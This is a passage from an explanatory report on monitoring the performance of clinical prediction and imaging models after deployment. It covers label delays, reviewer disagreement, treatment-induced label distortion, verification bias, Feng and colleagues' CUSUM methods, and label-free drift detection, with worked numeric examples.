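
The time limit can also change the label. According to *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, reviewers often find more adverse events when they spend longer on a record, and many studies cap reviews at 20 minutes. If a hospital cut its limit from 20 minutes to 10 to save money, it would probably record fewer events, and a model that predicts those events would seem to have started overpredicting them.

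Checks that use no labels take little time by comparison. In *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*, Faust, Wilson and colleagues describe a Mayo Clinic model that predicts which inpatients need palliative care. The staff had no labels, so they monitored the model's inputs and predicted probabilities, which took five to ten minutes twice a week.

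### How long labels take to arrive

A label can be late because the outcome hasn't happened yet or because nobody has reviewed the case. Kopanitsa gives typical delays for the four systems in the study. The last column below shows roughly how many new patients each system scored during the longest typical delay, assuming patients arrived evenly over 18 to 24 months.

| What the system predicts | Typical delay | New patients scored during the longest delay |
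|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 24–72 hours | 430–570 |
| Sepsis | 3–14 days | 500–660 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 2–8 weeks | 5,700–7,600 |
| Adverse outcome within 30 days, from CT or MR images | 7–30 days | 2,300–3,000 |

If the outpatient system developed a fault and the first affected patient's diagnosis took eight weeks to confirm, the system would have scored thousands more patients by then. The hospital would have only one label from after the fault, so the test would be just beginning.

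Delays for other tasks run from hours to years. For a model that predicts a patient's next potassium level, the label arrives when the laboratory reports the result. At the hospital in *Incidental Malignancies in the Emergency Department*, final CT reports usually arrived on the next business day but could take three days over weekends and holidays. For AI that screens for diabetic eye disease, expert grading of the images takes days to weeks and referral outcomes take months, according to Kopanitsa. For a model that predicts readmission within 90 days, the labels can't be complete until day 90.

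The slowest common label is the *interval cancer*, a cancer that appears after a clear screening test and before the next one is due. A complete count takes one to three years, depending on the screening schedule. A program that screens 50,000 women a year at two-year intervals will have screened another 100,000 before it can count every interval cancer among the women screened in a given week. Some of these cancers appear within months, so the program can look for an excess earlier, but only if it compares groups after the same length of follow-up.

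Any delay in labelling adds directly to the time before an alarm. If reviewers in the head CT example are a month behind, the alarm for a fall in sensitivity to 80% comes after 1.7 months instead of 0.7, and after 17 extra missed bleeds instead of seven. For a fall to 85%, it comes after 3.5 months instead of 2.5, and after 18 extra missed bleeds instead of 13. A backlog does the most harm when the fault is serious, because the test would otherwise have detected it quickly.

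Backlogs grow easily when clinicians fit reviews around other work. A radiologist with four hours a week for labeling would need three and a half years to label 5,060 scans at the teleradiology speed, or 24 weeks at 69 seconds a scan. The five breast surgeons took seven months to finish 1,336 records. In *Think sepsis, write sepsis, code sepsis*, a study of how hospitals code sepsis, physicians collected data from charts between July 2019 and October 2021.

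### How far reviewers disagree

Two reviewers will sometimes agree by chance, so researchers often measure agreement with *kappa*:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the reviewers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *How Well Do Discharge Diagnoses Identify Hospitalised Patients with Community-Acquired Infections?*, two experienced physicians independently reviewed the charts of Danish emergency patients and decided whether each had an infection. They agreed on 84.1% of patients. The reported kappa of 0.68 implies that they would have agreed on about 50% by chance.

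Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is harder to label because a doctor has to decide whether the patient has an infection, whether organs are failing and whether the infection is the cause. Rhee, Kadri and colleagues (2016), in *Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable*, gave five written cases to 94 doctors, most of them intensive care specialists. The doctors agreed little on whether a patient had sepsis at all (kappa 0.18). Those who felt strongly confident in using the sepsis definitions agreed with each other no more than the rest did.

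Every case described the patient's whole hospital stay, so a lack of information was not the problem. There were only five cases, though, and only about one in six of the invited doctors took part. A whole ward also includes many patients with an obvious diagnosis, and 90 of the 94 doctors gave the same answer in the one clear-cut case.

Agreement was better for real patients. Lopansri, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared diagnoses of 249 patients at seven US hospitals in *Physician agreement on the diagnosis of sepsis in the intensive care unit*. Each patient was classified as having sepsis, as having inflammation without infection, or as indeterminate. Kappa was 0.58 between the treating doctor's first impression and the verdict of three outside experts, who agreed on about 72% of patients. It was 0.79 between the local investigators' diagnosis at discharge and the experts' verdict, but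 the experts had seen the discharge diagnosis, so two independent panels would probably agree less.

Agreement between first and later diagnoses also varied by site of infection, with kappa averaging 0.24 for respiratory infections and 0.70 for infections at other sites. In a winter with many chest infections, labels based on early diagnoses would become less reliable, and a sepsis model could seem to get worse without any change in its predictions.

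Expert panels can't resolve every case. *Likelihood of Blood Culture Positivity Using SeptiCyte RAPID* draws on a study of 419 intensive care patients in which three experts could not classify 41 (9.8%), and the analysis left these patients out. A hospital that does the same will usually overestimate its model's accuracy, because patients the experts can't classify are likely to be hard for the model too.

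### What label error does to a measured error rate

When a condition is rare, even a few wrong labels can distort the measured sensitivity. Suppose a reviewer at the invented hospital catches 95% of bleeds and wrongly sees a bleed on 1% of the scans without one. In a month with 100 bleeds and 1,900 other scans, the reviewer labels 114 scans as bleeds, 95 correctly and 19 wrongly. The tool has a true sensitivity of 90%, so on average it flags 85.5 of the 95 real bleeds. It also flags 5% of scans without bleeding, which adds an average of 0.95 of the 19 mislabeled scans. Its measured sensitivity is therefore 86.45/114, or 76%.

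For any condition, if the reviewer and the tool make their mistakes independently,

measured sensitivity = ( πas + (1 − π)(1 − b)(1 − c) ) / ( πa + (1 − π)(1 − b) )

where π is the frequency of the condition, *a* and *b* are the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity, and *s* and *c* are the tool's. If *b* is 1, the measured sensitivity equals *s*, however many cases the reviewer misses. The reviewer's false positives cause the whole error here, and they matter more as the condition gets rarer. Measured specificity hardly changes, from 95% to 94.8%.

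A constant label error would lower the baseline and later results alike, but a change in labeling method could be mistaken for a change in the tool. If a careful panel labeled the baseline cases and this single reviewer labeled the later ones, measured sensitivity would fall from 90% to 76% even though the tool stayed the same.

Constant errors also make real changes harder to detect. With this reviewer, a true fall from 90% to 80% appears as a fall from 76% to 67.5%. By the earlier formula, detecting this fall takes 174 scans labeled as bleeds instead of 69, which requires about 3,050 scans in total instead of 1,380. A second radiologist could remove most of the problem by rechecking only the 114 scans a month that the first labeled as bleeds.

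Mistakes that the reviewer and the tool share raise the measured sensitivity instead. If the five bleeds that the reviewer overlooks are all among the ten that the tool missed, the measured sensitivity is 90 out of 95, or about 95%, rather than the true 90%. Shared mistakes are likely when faint bleeds are hard for both to detect, or when the reviewer sees the tool's answer before deciding. Hiding that answer, as the two radiologists in *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool* did, removes its influence on the reviewer but doesn't make faint bleeds easier to detect.

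### Labels for generated text

A generated visit note has no single right answer, so its label is a clinician's rating against a *rubric*, a written list of what to check and how to score it. A useful rubric distinguishes between including something nobody said, leaving out something important, and recording a detail such as a dose incorrectly. A single overall score can hide these differences, since a clear, complete note with the wrong dose might earn four out of five and still be the most dangerous in the sample.

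To use the tests described so far, a hospital has to turn the ratings into numbers. The simplest way is to count a note as wrong if it contains at least one error that could affect care, and use the share of wrong notes as the error rate. Detecting a rise in this rate from 5% to 10% takes 150 notes, the same number as detecting the equivalent fall in specificity, because every note counts toward the result.

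Those 150 labels can take a long time to produce, however, because a reviewer looking for omissions has to know what happened during the visit. If each visit lasts 15 minutes and reading the note takes another 2.5, a reviewer who listens to every recording in full needs about 44 hours for 150 notes. Having a second reviewer check every note brings the total to about 88 hours. Checking only for wrong or invented statements may be quicker, but it can't show what the note left out.

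Experts also word correct answers differently. *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance* tested software that answers questions from the records of patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. To create the reference answers, experts independently answered 500 such questions. They agreed directly on 65.2%, and kappa ranged from 0.57 to 0.69 across three levels of question. Another 143 answers entered the reference set after adjudication. The experts' answers were interchangeable in 39.2% of the adjudicated cases, differed in a clinically insignificant way in 36.4%, and disagreed in a clinically significant way in only 8.4%.

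A monitor that counted every departure from one expert's answer as an error would therefore mostly count harmless differences. A whole visit note leaves more room for acceptable variation than these specific questions about a record, so agreement on notes could well be lower unless the rubric specifies which differences matter.

### Privacy, record linkage and lost patients

Reviewers need access to patients' records, which limits who can do the work. In the study by Lopansri and colleagues, outside experts received standardized forms with each patient's clinical information instead of full medical records. Forms like these reduce how much private information leaves a hospital, but somebody has to fill them in, and the experts can't see anything the forms leave out. For AI-generated notes, the hospital also has to decide whether to keep recordings of the visits, because it can't check the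 notes for omissions later without them.

Predictions and outcomes often sit in separate databases. Denmark gives every resident a personal identification number, which researchers can use to link hospital charts to national registers. *Think sepsis, write sepsis, code sepsis* linked its chart reviews to administrative data through pseudonymized identifiers, codes that replace names but still show which records belong to the same patient. Without a shared identifier, a hospital has to match names and birth dates, and some matches will fail.

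Patients who seek care elsewhere can make a good model look wrong. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 120 of 1,000 discharged patients will return to a hospital within 30 days, but 30 of them go to a hospital whose records are not linked. The first hospital counts 90 readmissions, and the model seems to overestimate risk by a third. If a new emergency department opens nearby and 50 patients go elsewhere instead of 30, the observed readmission rate drops from 9% to 7%. A monitor could then raise an alarm, although neither the patients' health nor the model has changed.

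The hospital can't exclude patients who were readmitted elsewhere, because in its records they look the same as patients who stayed well. It can contact a random sample instead. If 30 of the 910 patients with no recorded readmission were readmitted elsewhere, calling 300 of the 910 would identify about ten of them, enough for a rough correction.

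## When treatment and selective testing distort the labels

Even if a hospital collects every label on time and without error, it can misjudge its model, because the prediction may have changed the patient's outcome. For example, suppose a sepsis model warns that a patient will deteriorate, a doctor gives antibiotics, and the patient recovers. The monitor then counts a correct warning as a false alarm. The antibiotics are a *confounding medical intervention*, meaning a treatment that changes the outcome the model was predicting. The prediction itself often prompts such treatments.

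### How a good model appears to fail

Suppose a sepsis model scores 1,000 ward patients and flags 100 of them. Without early antibiotics, 60 of the flagged patients and 20 of the other 900 would deteriorate. Doctors give early antibiotics to 80 of the flagged patients, and the drugs prevent three quarters of the deteriorations that would have occurred in those 80.

| | Patients | Would deteriorate without early antibiotics | Actually deteriorate |
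|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, treated early | 80 | 48 | 12 |
| Flagged, not treated early | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| Not flagged | 900 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 80 | 44 |

Without treatment, 60 of the 100 flagged patients would have deteriorated, so the model's positive predictive value is really 60%. The alerts prevented 36 of those deteriorations, which the records count as false positives, so the positive predictive value appears to be 24%. The model also missed 20 deteriorations, so its sensitivity appears to be 24 out of 44, or 55%, when it is really 60 out of 80, or 75%. Labeling ten times as many patients would make these estimates more precise but would not correct the error.

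Measured performance can also improve while the model gets worse. Suppose the model declines until only 40 of the 100 patients it flags would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors trust it less and treat only 20 of the 100. If the drugs work as well as before, 34 of the flagged patients deteriorate. The measured predictive value therefore rises from 24% to 34%, even though the true value has fallen from 60% to 40%.

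In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) show how large the distortion can become. They took the records behind a published model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients, relabeled some of the flagged but untreated patients as treated, and erased some of those patients' bad outcomes. As they raised both the share treated and the share of treatments that worked, the measured AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although the model's scores never changed. An AUROC below 0.5 means the model seems to rank patients backwards, because the remaining bad outcomes are mostly among patients with low scores. The 0.24 comes from the extreme case where doctors treat every flagged patient and the treatment always works, so a real hospital would see a smaller effect.

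A hospital that believed such figures might abandon a useful model or retrain it. Retraining could do more harm than the original misreading. A new model trained on the records in the table would estimate a 24% risk for patients like the flagged ones. If doctors act only on risks above 30%, these patients would no longer get the antibiotics that had lowered their risk.

The table's negative predictive value, 880 out of 900, is correct because the alerts did not change the care of unflagged patients. Ansari and colleagues prove that this holds whenever a model affects care only through its alerts. If doctors also see the scores and treat patients just below the threshold, the negative predictive value will look better than it is.

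This problem mostly doesn't affect models that detect a present condition, because later treatment doesn't change whether a head scan showed bleeding. Their labels have other weaknesses, because they depend on who gets a confirming test and what the reviewer has already seen.

### Monitoring only untreated patients

An obvious solution is to check the model only on patients whose outcome nobody altered. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022), Jean Feng of the University of California, San Francisco, and colleagues there and at the FDA worked out when this is valid. They consider models that predict outcomes under standard care, and monitor these models on patients who received only standard care.

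The overall error rate among untreated patients is misleading because this group contains too few high-risk patients, and how few depends on how much doctors trust the model. In the table, the model was wrong about 28 of the 920 patients who got no early antibiotics (eight false alarms and 20 missed deteriorations), an error rate of 3.0%. If doctors treated only 20 flagged patients instead of 80, chosen in the same way, the untreated group would include 60 more flagged patients and the error rate would rise to 5.3%. A monitor could then raise an alarm even though only the doctors' behavior had changed. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues, an ordinary CUSUM on the error rate raised far too many false alarms after trust in the model increased.

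The positive predictive value among untreated patients is 60% in both cases. It is a *conditional* measure, which describes what happens to patients who received a given prediction and so doesn't depend on how many there are. The calibration curve, which gives the observed risk at each level of predicted risk, is also conditional. Feng and colleagues prove that a hospital can monitor conditional measures using only untreated patients if either of two conditions holds.

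The first is *conditional exchangeability*, also known as no unmeasured confounding. Among patients with the same predicted risk, treated and untreated patients must have the same chance of deteriorating without treatment. The hospital can relax this assumption by comparing patients who also match on other recorded facts that influence treatment. But doctors often notice things that nobody records. If they pick out the sickest flagged patients, the 80 they treat might include 54 of the 60 who would deteriorate without treatment. Six of the 20 untreated patients would then deteriorate, and the predictive value would appear to be 30%.

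The second condition, *time-constant selection bias*, allows this kind of choice as long as its effect stays the same. Let R(q) be the true risk without extra treatment among all patients with predicted risk *q*, and U(q) the risk among the untreated ones. The condition is that

R(q) − U(q) = h(q)

where h(q) may differ between levels of predicted risk but not over time. In the example, the gap is 60 − 30 = 30 percentage points. If the true predictive value later falls to 50%, the value among untreated patients falls to 20%, so the hospital measures the ten-point drop correctly even though both levels are wrong. It can therefore run the tolerated-drop test but not the fixed-minimum test.

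The second condition can hold when a doctor first makes a tentative decision using information the model lacks, then sometimes adds treatment because of the prediction but never withdraws it. The condition fails if doctors get better at recognizing who needs treatment. Suppose that, with a new blood test, the 80 patients they treat include 57 of the 60 who would deteriorate without treatment. Only three of the 20 untreated patients would deteriorate, and the apparent predictive value would fall from 30% to 15% with no change in the model. Hospitals can't fully verify either condition, because nobody observes what would have happened to treated patients without treatment.

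### A CUSUM with changing limits

Even when one of the conditions holds, an ordinary CUSUM fits poorly because it assumes a known baseline and a fixed alarm limit. Feng and colleagues designed a version based on the *score*, a measure of how strongly each new case suggests a change. In its simplest form, the score is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the expected risk. A patient with an expected risk of 30% adds 0.70 to the total after deteriorating and subtracts 0.30 otherwise. If the 30% is right, the average score for such patients is 0.3 × 0.70 − 0.7 × 0.30 = 0. If their true risk has risen to 40%, the average is 0.10.

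The monitor estimates each patient's expected risk from earlier patients only, so a case can't influence the standard it is judged by. For every possible starting point, it then adds up the scores from that point to the present, and it keeps the total furthest from zero. This lets it look for a change without knowing when it began or whether risks went up or down.

To set the limit, the monitor repeatedly simulates outcomes for the untreated patients who actually arrived, as if nothing had changed. It places the limit so that only the permitted share of simulated histories crosses it. The limit has to change with the patient mix because outcomes vary much more among patients with a 50% risk than among those with a 2% risk. When doctors begin treating more high-risk patients, chance swings in the remaining untreated group become smaller. The permitted false-alarm rate applies to a monitoring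 period of fixed length. In simulations with few baseline patients, false alarms were more frequent than intended, but the excess disappeared as the baseline grew.

### Clinician trust and the nausea model

The more closely doctors follow a model, the fewer high-risk patients remain untreated. Feng and colleagues simulated three levels of doctors' trust in the model. At the lowest level, treatment was unrelated to the prediction. At the middle level, the chance of treatment equaled the predicted risk. At the highest, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. When the model's errors grew mainly among high-risk patients, more trust greatly delayed the alarm. When errors grew equally among patients with the lowest and highest risks, trust made little difference and may have shortened the delay.

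The later conference version, *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (2024), compared this CUSUM with *inverse weighting*, which gives an untreated patient more weight when similar patients are rarely left untreated. If one in 20 similar patients goes untreated, that patient counts 20 times. When trust was high, the weighted monitor had no power, even though it was given the true treatment probabilities, which a hospital would have to estimate. The score-based CUSUM also lost power, but did better.

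Violating the second condition can also hide a real decline. In another simulation from the 2022 paper, the model's performance dropped just as doctors began to rely more on information it lacked, and power fell by 30%. Feng and colleagues consider this timing unlikely because doctors rarely know exactly when a model goes wrong.

The test on real patients used 2,434 surgical records from San Francisco. The model predicted nausea and vomiting after surgery. It was trained on data from January 2018 to May 2019, then frozen. The monitor used 200 patients as a baseline and started in mid-December 2019, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 20%. Patients who had received at least two anti-nausea drugs counted as treated. The monitor raised an alarm in late 2020, and its chart suggested that the change had begun in May, about half a year earlier.

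Feng and colleagues suggest three possible causes: a new policy on anti-nausea drugs, a different mix of surgical patients during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the effects of the virus on patients' health. The drug policy could have triggered the alarm without any fault in the model, because it may have changed which patients stayed in the untreated group. It may also have changed their care, since patients who received one drug still counted as untreated. The analysis assumed conditional exchangeability and could not confirm it. The study was also retrospective, and the model's predictions did not guide treatment, so it tested the method on unequal treatment but not on the feedback that makes sepsis alerts hard to monitor.

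A second version of the nausea model was retrained every ten patients, with 40% of the data used for retraining and 60% for monitoring. Monitoring raised no alarm, and the model's AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.63 in the 2022 paper and from 0.54 to 0.59 in the 2024 version. But its monitoring started only in October 2020, months after the apparent change, so its results cannot be fairly compared with those of the frozen model.

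### Choosing what to monitor

Hospitals can also change what they measure or how they assign treatment. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares six designs for a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days. After seeing the prediction, a clinician either books a follow-up appointment within five days or discharges the patient without one. The model predicts a separate risk for each choice.

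The designs combine three criteria with two sources of data. In one, clinicians decide as usual. In the other, a computer assigns follow-up at random, with known probabilities that may favor the recommended choice.

| What the monitor checks | Assumptions with random assignment | Assumptions with ordinary care |
|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values stay above a minimum | Every patient can receive either option | The same, plus no unmeasured confounding |
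| Predictive values stay above a minimum in each chosen group | Every patient can receive either option | The same, plus no unmeasured confounding |
| Predicted risks are not too extreme in any group | Neither assumption | No unmeasured confounding |

A predicted risk is too extreme if it is closer to 0% or 100% than the true risk is, such as a prediction of 80% for patients whose true risk is 70%. The third criterion compares each patient's outcome with the prediction for the option they received, so it needs no inverse weights. Under ordinary care, the first two criteria also require a preliminary study of how clinicians choose between the options once the model is in use.

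Feng and colleagues simulated 12 kinds of decline, each starting at patient 500 of 4,000, and set the monitors' false-alarm rate at 10%. They varied the size of the decline, which patients it affected and whether it occurred with or without follow-up. A monitor that ignored the effects of treatment was erratic. It was one of the slowest to detect the decline in some cases but the fastest when the decline affected everyone, partly because the measured predictive value had already dropped when the model went into use. Among the six valid designs, the third criterion was consistently the most powerful.

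Random assignment sped up detection of a decline among patients with follow-up but slowed it among the others, because ordinary care left more patients without follow-up. For the third criterion, the two data sources performed about equally well, so the researchers judged ordinary care a reasonable choice.

That conclusion comes from a simulation that favored the ordinary-care design, because it assumed that clinicians' choices depended on no hidden facts about the patient, as that design requires. Randomization helps a real hospital more than the power curves show, because it makes that assumption unnecessary. The third criterion can raise an alarm over a small group for which the model was never well calibrated, so staff have to check whether anything has changed.

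### Estimating what treatment prevented

Ansari and colleagues object that both of these approaches report whether performance has changed but not by how much. They propose estimating how many bad outcomes the model prevented and adding them back. Let *E* be the change in the overall rate of deterioration that the model caused. Then

true positive predictive value = observed value − E / (share of patients flagged)

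To find *E*, the hospital multiplies the average effect of treatment on treated patients by the share of patients treated, both before and after release, and subtracts the earlier result from the later one. In the sepsis example, early antibiotics cut the risk among treated patients from 48/80 to 12/80, a change of −0.45. If doctors treated no patients before release and 8% after, *E* = −0.45 × 0.08 = −0.036. The corrected predictive value is then 0.24 + 0.036/0.10 = 0.60, which matches the true value.

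The hospital needs a good estimate of the treatment's effect. If it estimated that early antibiotics reduced the risk by 30 points when the true reduction was 45, it would calculate a predictive value of 48%. An estimate of 60 points would give 72%. Both errors are larger than the ten-point decline that a hospital might be monitoring for. The error shrinks when the model redirects treatment without increasing it, for example when an intensive care unit is always full and alerts affect only who gets the beds.

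In simulations with a million patients, the corrected estimates stayed close to the model's true performance, while the uncorrected predictive value was off by about 65% of its true value when the treatment rate had risen by 16 percentage points. But in Ansari and colleagues' simulations, treatment decisions did not depend on information that only clinicians had. The simulations therefore show that the algebra works, but they don't show that a hospital could estimate the treatment effect from its own records. The method also covers only yes-or-no outcomes, one prediction per patient, and models that influence doctors only through alerts.

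Adding treatment to the model's inputs usually fails, though it looks simpler. Doctors give antibiotics to sicker patients, so an ordinary model may associate antibiotics with higher risk and raise its estimate for a patient they are protecting. *Making predictions under interventions* makes the same objection to clinicians' common practice of changing a risk calculator's inputs to see what a treatment would achieve, since inputs that predict risk do not necessarily cause it.

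A hospital can also track how many patients deteriorate, which is the outcome it cares about most. In the example, that number fell from 80 to 44. But Ansari and colleagues point out that outcomes may fail to improve because doctors ignore an accurate model or have no effective treatment, and may improve because of the season or other changes in care. Outcome rates are worth tracking, but they aren't enough to identify a faulty model.

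### When only some patients get the confirming test

A diagnostic tool's prediction often determines whether a patient gets a label. Doctors order biopsies for patients the tool flags and send most of the others home. Feng and colleagues trace the resulting *verification bias* to work by Begg and Greenes in 1983 and describe it as an early form of the feedback problem.

Suppose 500 of 10,000 patients have a cancer, and a tool flags 400 of them along with 600 healthy patients. All 1,000 flagged patients have a biopsy. Of the 9,000 unflagged patients, 100 have the cancer, but only 5% have a biopsy. If those 5% are typical of the unflagged group, their biopsies find five cancers. The tool then seems to have caught 400 of 405 cancers, or 99%, when its true sensitivity is 80%. If its true sensitivity fell to 60%, its measured sensitivity would still be 97%.

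The standard correction counts each biopsied patient from the unflagged group 20 times, since one in 20 of that group had a biopsy. The five cancers found there count as 100, so the estimated sensitivity is 400 out of 500, or 80%, which is correct. With so few cancers found, chance can change the estimate substantially. Finding three instead of five would give 87%, and finding eight would give 71%.

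The correction can increase the error if doctors choose whom to test. Suppose they biopsy the 5% of unflagged patients who worry them most and find 40 of the 100 missed cancers. The true sensitivity is 80%, and the uncorrected estimate is 91%. Because only one in 20 unflagged patients was biopsied, the correction counts each of the 40 cancers 20 times, which gives 800 missed cancers and an estimated sensitivity of 33%. The problem is again unmeasured confounding, which here affects who is tested rather than who is treated.

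### Reviewers who have seen the AI's answer

Reviewers who see a tool's answers are likely to share more of its mistakes, which makes the tool look more sensitive than it is. If the tool's influence on reviewers grows over time, that growth can also hide a decline in sensitivity.

Suppose reviewers who see the head CT tool's results at first accept four of its ten monthly misses as normal scans. They count 96 bleeds, of which the tool detected 90, and calculate a sensitivity of 94%. The tool's true sensitivity then falls to 80%, and the reviewers, after months of working with it, accept 15 of its 20 misses. They now count 85 bleeds, of which the tool detected 80, so the measured sensitivity is still 94% even though the number of missed bleeds has doubled.

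Routine radiology reports are among the easiest labels to obtain, but the tool's flag can influence them if the radiologist sees it before writing. The alternative that best avoids this influence is a second reading by someone who sees neither the flag nor the first report. Radiologists could also record a brief first impression before seeing the software's result, but this would defeat the purpose of a tool that moves urgent scans to the front of the queue. A hospital can limit the extra work by arranging blind readings for only a random sample of scans.

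It is hard to say how large the effect is in routine monitoring. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues list verification bias and *automation bias* (the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's answer) among the open problems in monitoring research.

### When the outcome is redefined

Hospitals sometimes change what counts as the outcome. Suppose a sepsis model flags 100 patients a month, and 60 of them meet the hospital's definition of sepsis. If the hospital adopts a stricter definition that only 45 of the same patients meet, the measured predictive value falls from 60% to 45%, even though the patients, their care and the model's scores are the same. A new billing rule that encourages staff to record sepsis more often would raise the measured value and could hide a real decline.

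The hospital can separate the two by labeling one set of cases under both definitions and calculating a new baseline. This requires extra labels just when the old ones have lost much of their value. Somebody also has to tell the monitoring team about the change, since other departments usually set the coding rules and clinical definitions.

A prediction can also help produce the label later used to check it. Feng and colleagues note that emergency departments may be more likely to readmit patients whom a model had flagged as high-risk. If doctors would normally admit 50 of 100 such patients who return, but admit 60 after seeing the scores, ten more predictions count as correct because the scores influenced the doctors. This makes the model look more accurate, whereas in the sepsis example, acting on a prediction made it look wrong. Using death as the outcome avoids this effect, although treatment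 can still change whether a patient dies.

### Random checks, withheld alerts and silent running

The most reliable remedy for selective verification is to confirm the diagnosis in a random sample of unflagged patients. For head CT, this takes only a radiologist's time. In the cancer example, checking a random 5% of unflagged patients would mean 450 biopsies to find five cancers, exposing 445 healthy people to the risks of an invasive procedure. A harmless substitute, such as later follow-up, is slower and may miss some cancers, but it is usually the only acceptable choice.

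When treatment distorts the labels, the hospital can withhold the alert for a random group of patients. Doctors treat them as they would have without the model, and the hospital compares the hidden predictions with the outcomes. This avoids untestable assumptions about how doctors choose whom to treat, but a patient may die because an alert was withheld.

In the sepsis example, the usual sample-size formula shows that detecting a fall in positive predictive value from 60% to 50%, with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, takes about 150 flagged patients whose doctors never see the alert. If the model is still working, showing the alerts would have prevented 36 deteriorations per 100 flagged patients, so one such test results in about 54 avoidable deteriorations. The hospital could instead use only the 20 in 100 flagged patients whom doctors leave untreated anyway. This would take about 750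 flagged patients and cause no additional harm, but the test's validity would depend on how doctors chose which patients to leave untreated.

Ansari and colleagues also object that once a tool has become part of standard care, withholding it may unfairly deprive some patients of attention. This objection is strong for a tool with a proven benefit but weaker for most products now in use, because few have been through a trial that measured patient outcomes. If nobody knows whether an alert helps, patients who don't get it may lose nothing, and a randomized comparison would show whether the tool is worth having. The best time for such a comparison is during a gradual rollout, when some wards have to wait for the tool anyway.

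A less drastic version would withhold alerts only for patients close to the threshold, where the benefit of treatment is least certain, though the hospital would learn little about the highest-risk patients. Feng and colleagues mention *encouragement designs*, which randomize how strongly the system prompts a clinician, who remains free to decide. A hospital might even randomize the intervention itself if it is a follow-up appointment, but it could not randomize antibiotics for patients who probably have sepsis.

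In *silent running*, also called shadow testing, the software records its predictions but shows them to no one. Before launch, this deprives patients of nothing they already had and provides a baseline that the model's own alerts haven't distorted. The editorial *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice* notes that most of the articles it introduces did not address shadow testing or prospective trials.

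Silent running is much less useful after launch. Switching off a tool for a month withholds its alerts from every patient instead of a random few, and anything else that changes that month will affect the comparison. Testing a new version silently beside the old one still produces distorted labels, because doctors are acting on the old version's alerts. In the sepsis example, a new version that flagged the same 100 patients would appear to have a predictive value of 24%, even though no doctor saw its predictions.

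## Monitoring without labels

A hospital has a model's inputs and predictions as soon as the software runs, often weeks before the labels arrive and before treatment has had time to change the outcome. Label-free monitoring uses only these inputs and predictions. It takes almost no clinician time, but it can't measure accuracy directly, so every method needs an assumption that connects what the hospital can observe with how often the model is wrong.

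### Two hospitals that no label-free method can tell apart

Suppose two hospitals, A and B, use the same model to predict which ward patients will deteriorate. Each has 1,000 patients this month, and the two sets of charts are identical, so the model produces the same scores and flags 100 patients at each. But at hospital B, an infection that the charts don't record is spreading among patients who look low-risk.

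| | Flagged patients who deteriorate | Unflagged patients who deteriorate | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 60 of 100 | 20 of 900 | 75% | 60% |
| Hospital B | 40 of 100 | 40 of 900 | 50% | 40% |

A label-free monitor calculates its result from the charts and scores, which are the same at both hospitals. If it has a 5% chance of a false alarm at hospital A, where the model works as intended, it has the same 5% chance of an alarm at hospital B. More patients or a better statistic would not help. To tell the hospitals apart, somebody must either collect labels or assume that one of the situations doesn't occur.

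In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) argue that earlier label-free methods may work well in some settings but have no guarantees, because they depend on correlations that don't hold everywhere.

Diagnostic images are a partial exception. The image mostly determines the correct answer, such as whether a head scan shows a bleed, so a second reader can find what the tool missed. That reader may be another AI model, but the hospital then has to assume that the second model is right when the first is wrong.

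### Missing data and unusual images

The simplest label-free check is to count missing inputs. Suppose a laboratory value is normally missing for 5% of patients when a model runs, and the hospital scores 67 patients a day. The hospital would expect three or four missing values a day, and a Shewhart chart would raise an alarm at nine or more. If a software change in the laboratory raises that share to 15%, the chart has about a 70% chance of raising an alarm on the first day.

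Using data quality to monitor a model without labels assumes that the model gets worse when its data get worse. Evidence from the four systems that Kopanitsa followed supports this assumption. Standardized coefficients linking missing data to the calibration slope ranged from −0.21 to −0.42, where zero would mean no association. For patient demographics, they ranged from −0.03 to −0.06, and every confidence interval included zero. In the two systems for acutely ill patients, the inputs that increasingly went missing were mainly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and structured notes. How often staff acknowledged or overrode the alerts is also easy to track, but it had no clear association with calibration. A hospital can't determine from these coefficients how much missing data should trigger an alarm.

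Complete inputs can still be the wrong ones. Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control*, most of them researchers at the FDA, used control charts to detect images that a model was never meant to receive. In one test, the intended images were horizontal CT slices and the unwanted ones were vertical slices. The method has three steps:

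1. A neural network condenses each slice into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*.
2. The monitor measures how similar each embedding is to the average embedding of the training images.
3. It averages the similarities for each day and plots them on a control chart.

The researchers simulated 60 days with 100 slices a day. For the first 30 days, up to 1% of slices were vertical, and after that 3% to 5% were. A CUSUM chart raised an alarm two days after the change. A Shewhart chart raised one on day 37, but the values for the following days were back within its limits, so staff might have dismissed it as a fluke.

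With a network trained without labels, the monitor caught only 1.4% of vertical slices. Training the network on slices labeled by direction raised this to 98%, but the monitor then also flagged 15% of the correct slices. A hospital that checked 100 slices a day one by one, with one of them wrong, would get about 15 false flags, which is a good reason to chart daily averages instead. The images were also only 28 by 28 pixels, so performance on full-size scans may differ.

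This method assumes that a model makes more mistakes on images unlike those it was trained on. That assumption is safe for a slice in the wrong direction, but less safe for subtler changes, such as a new scanner or an older patient population.

### Whether image drift predicts lost accuracy

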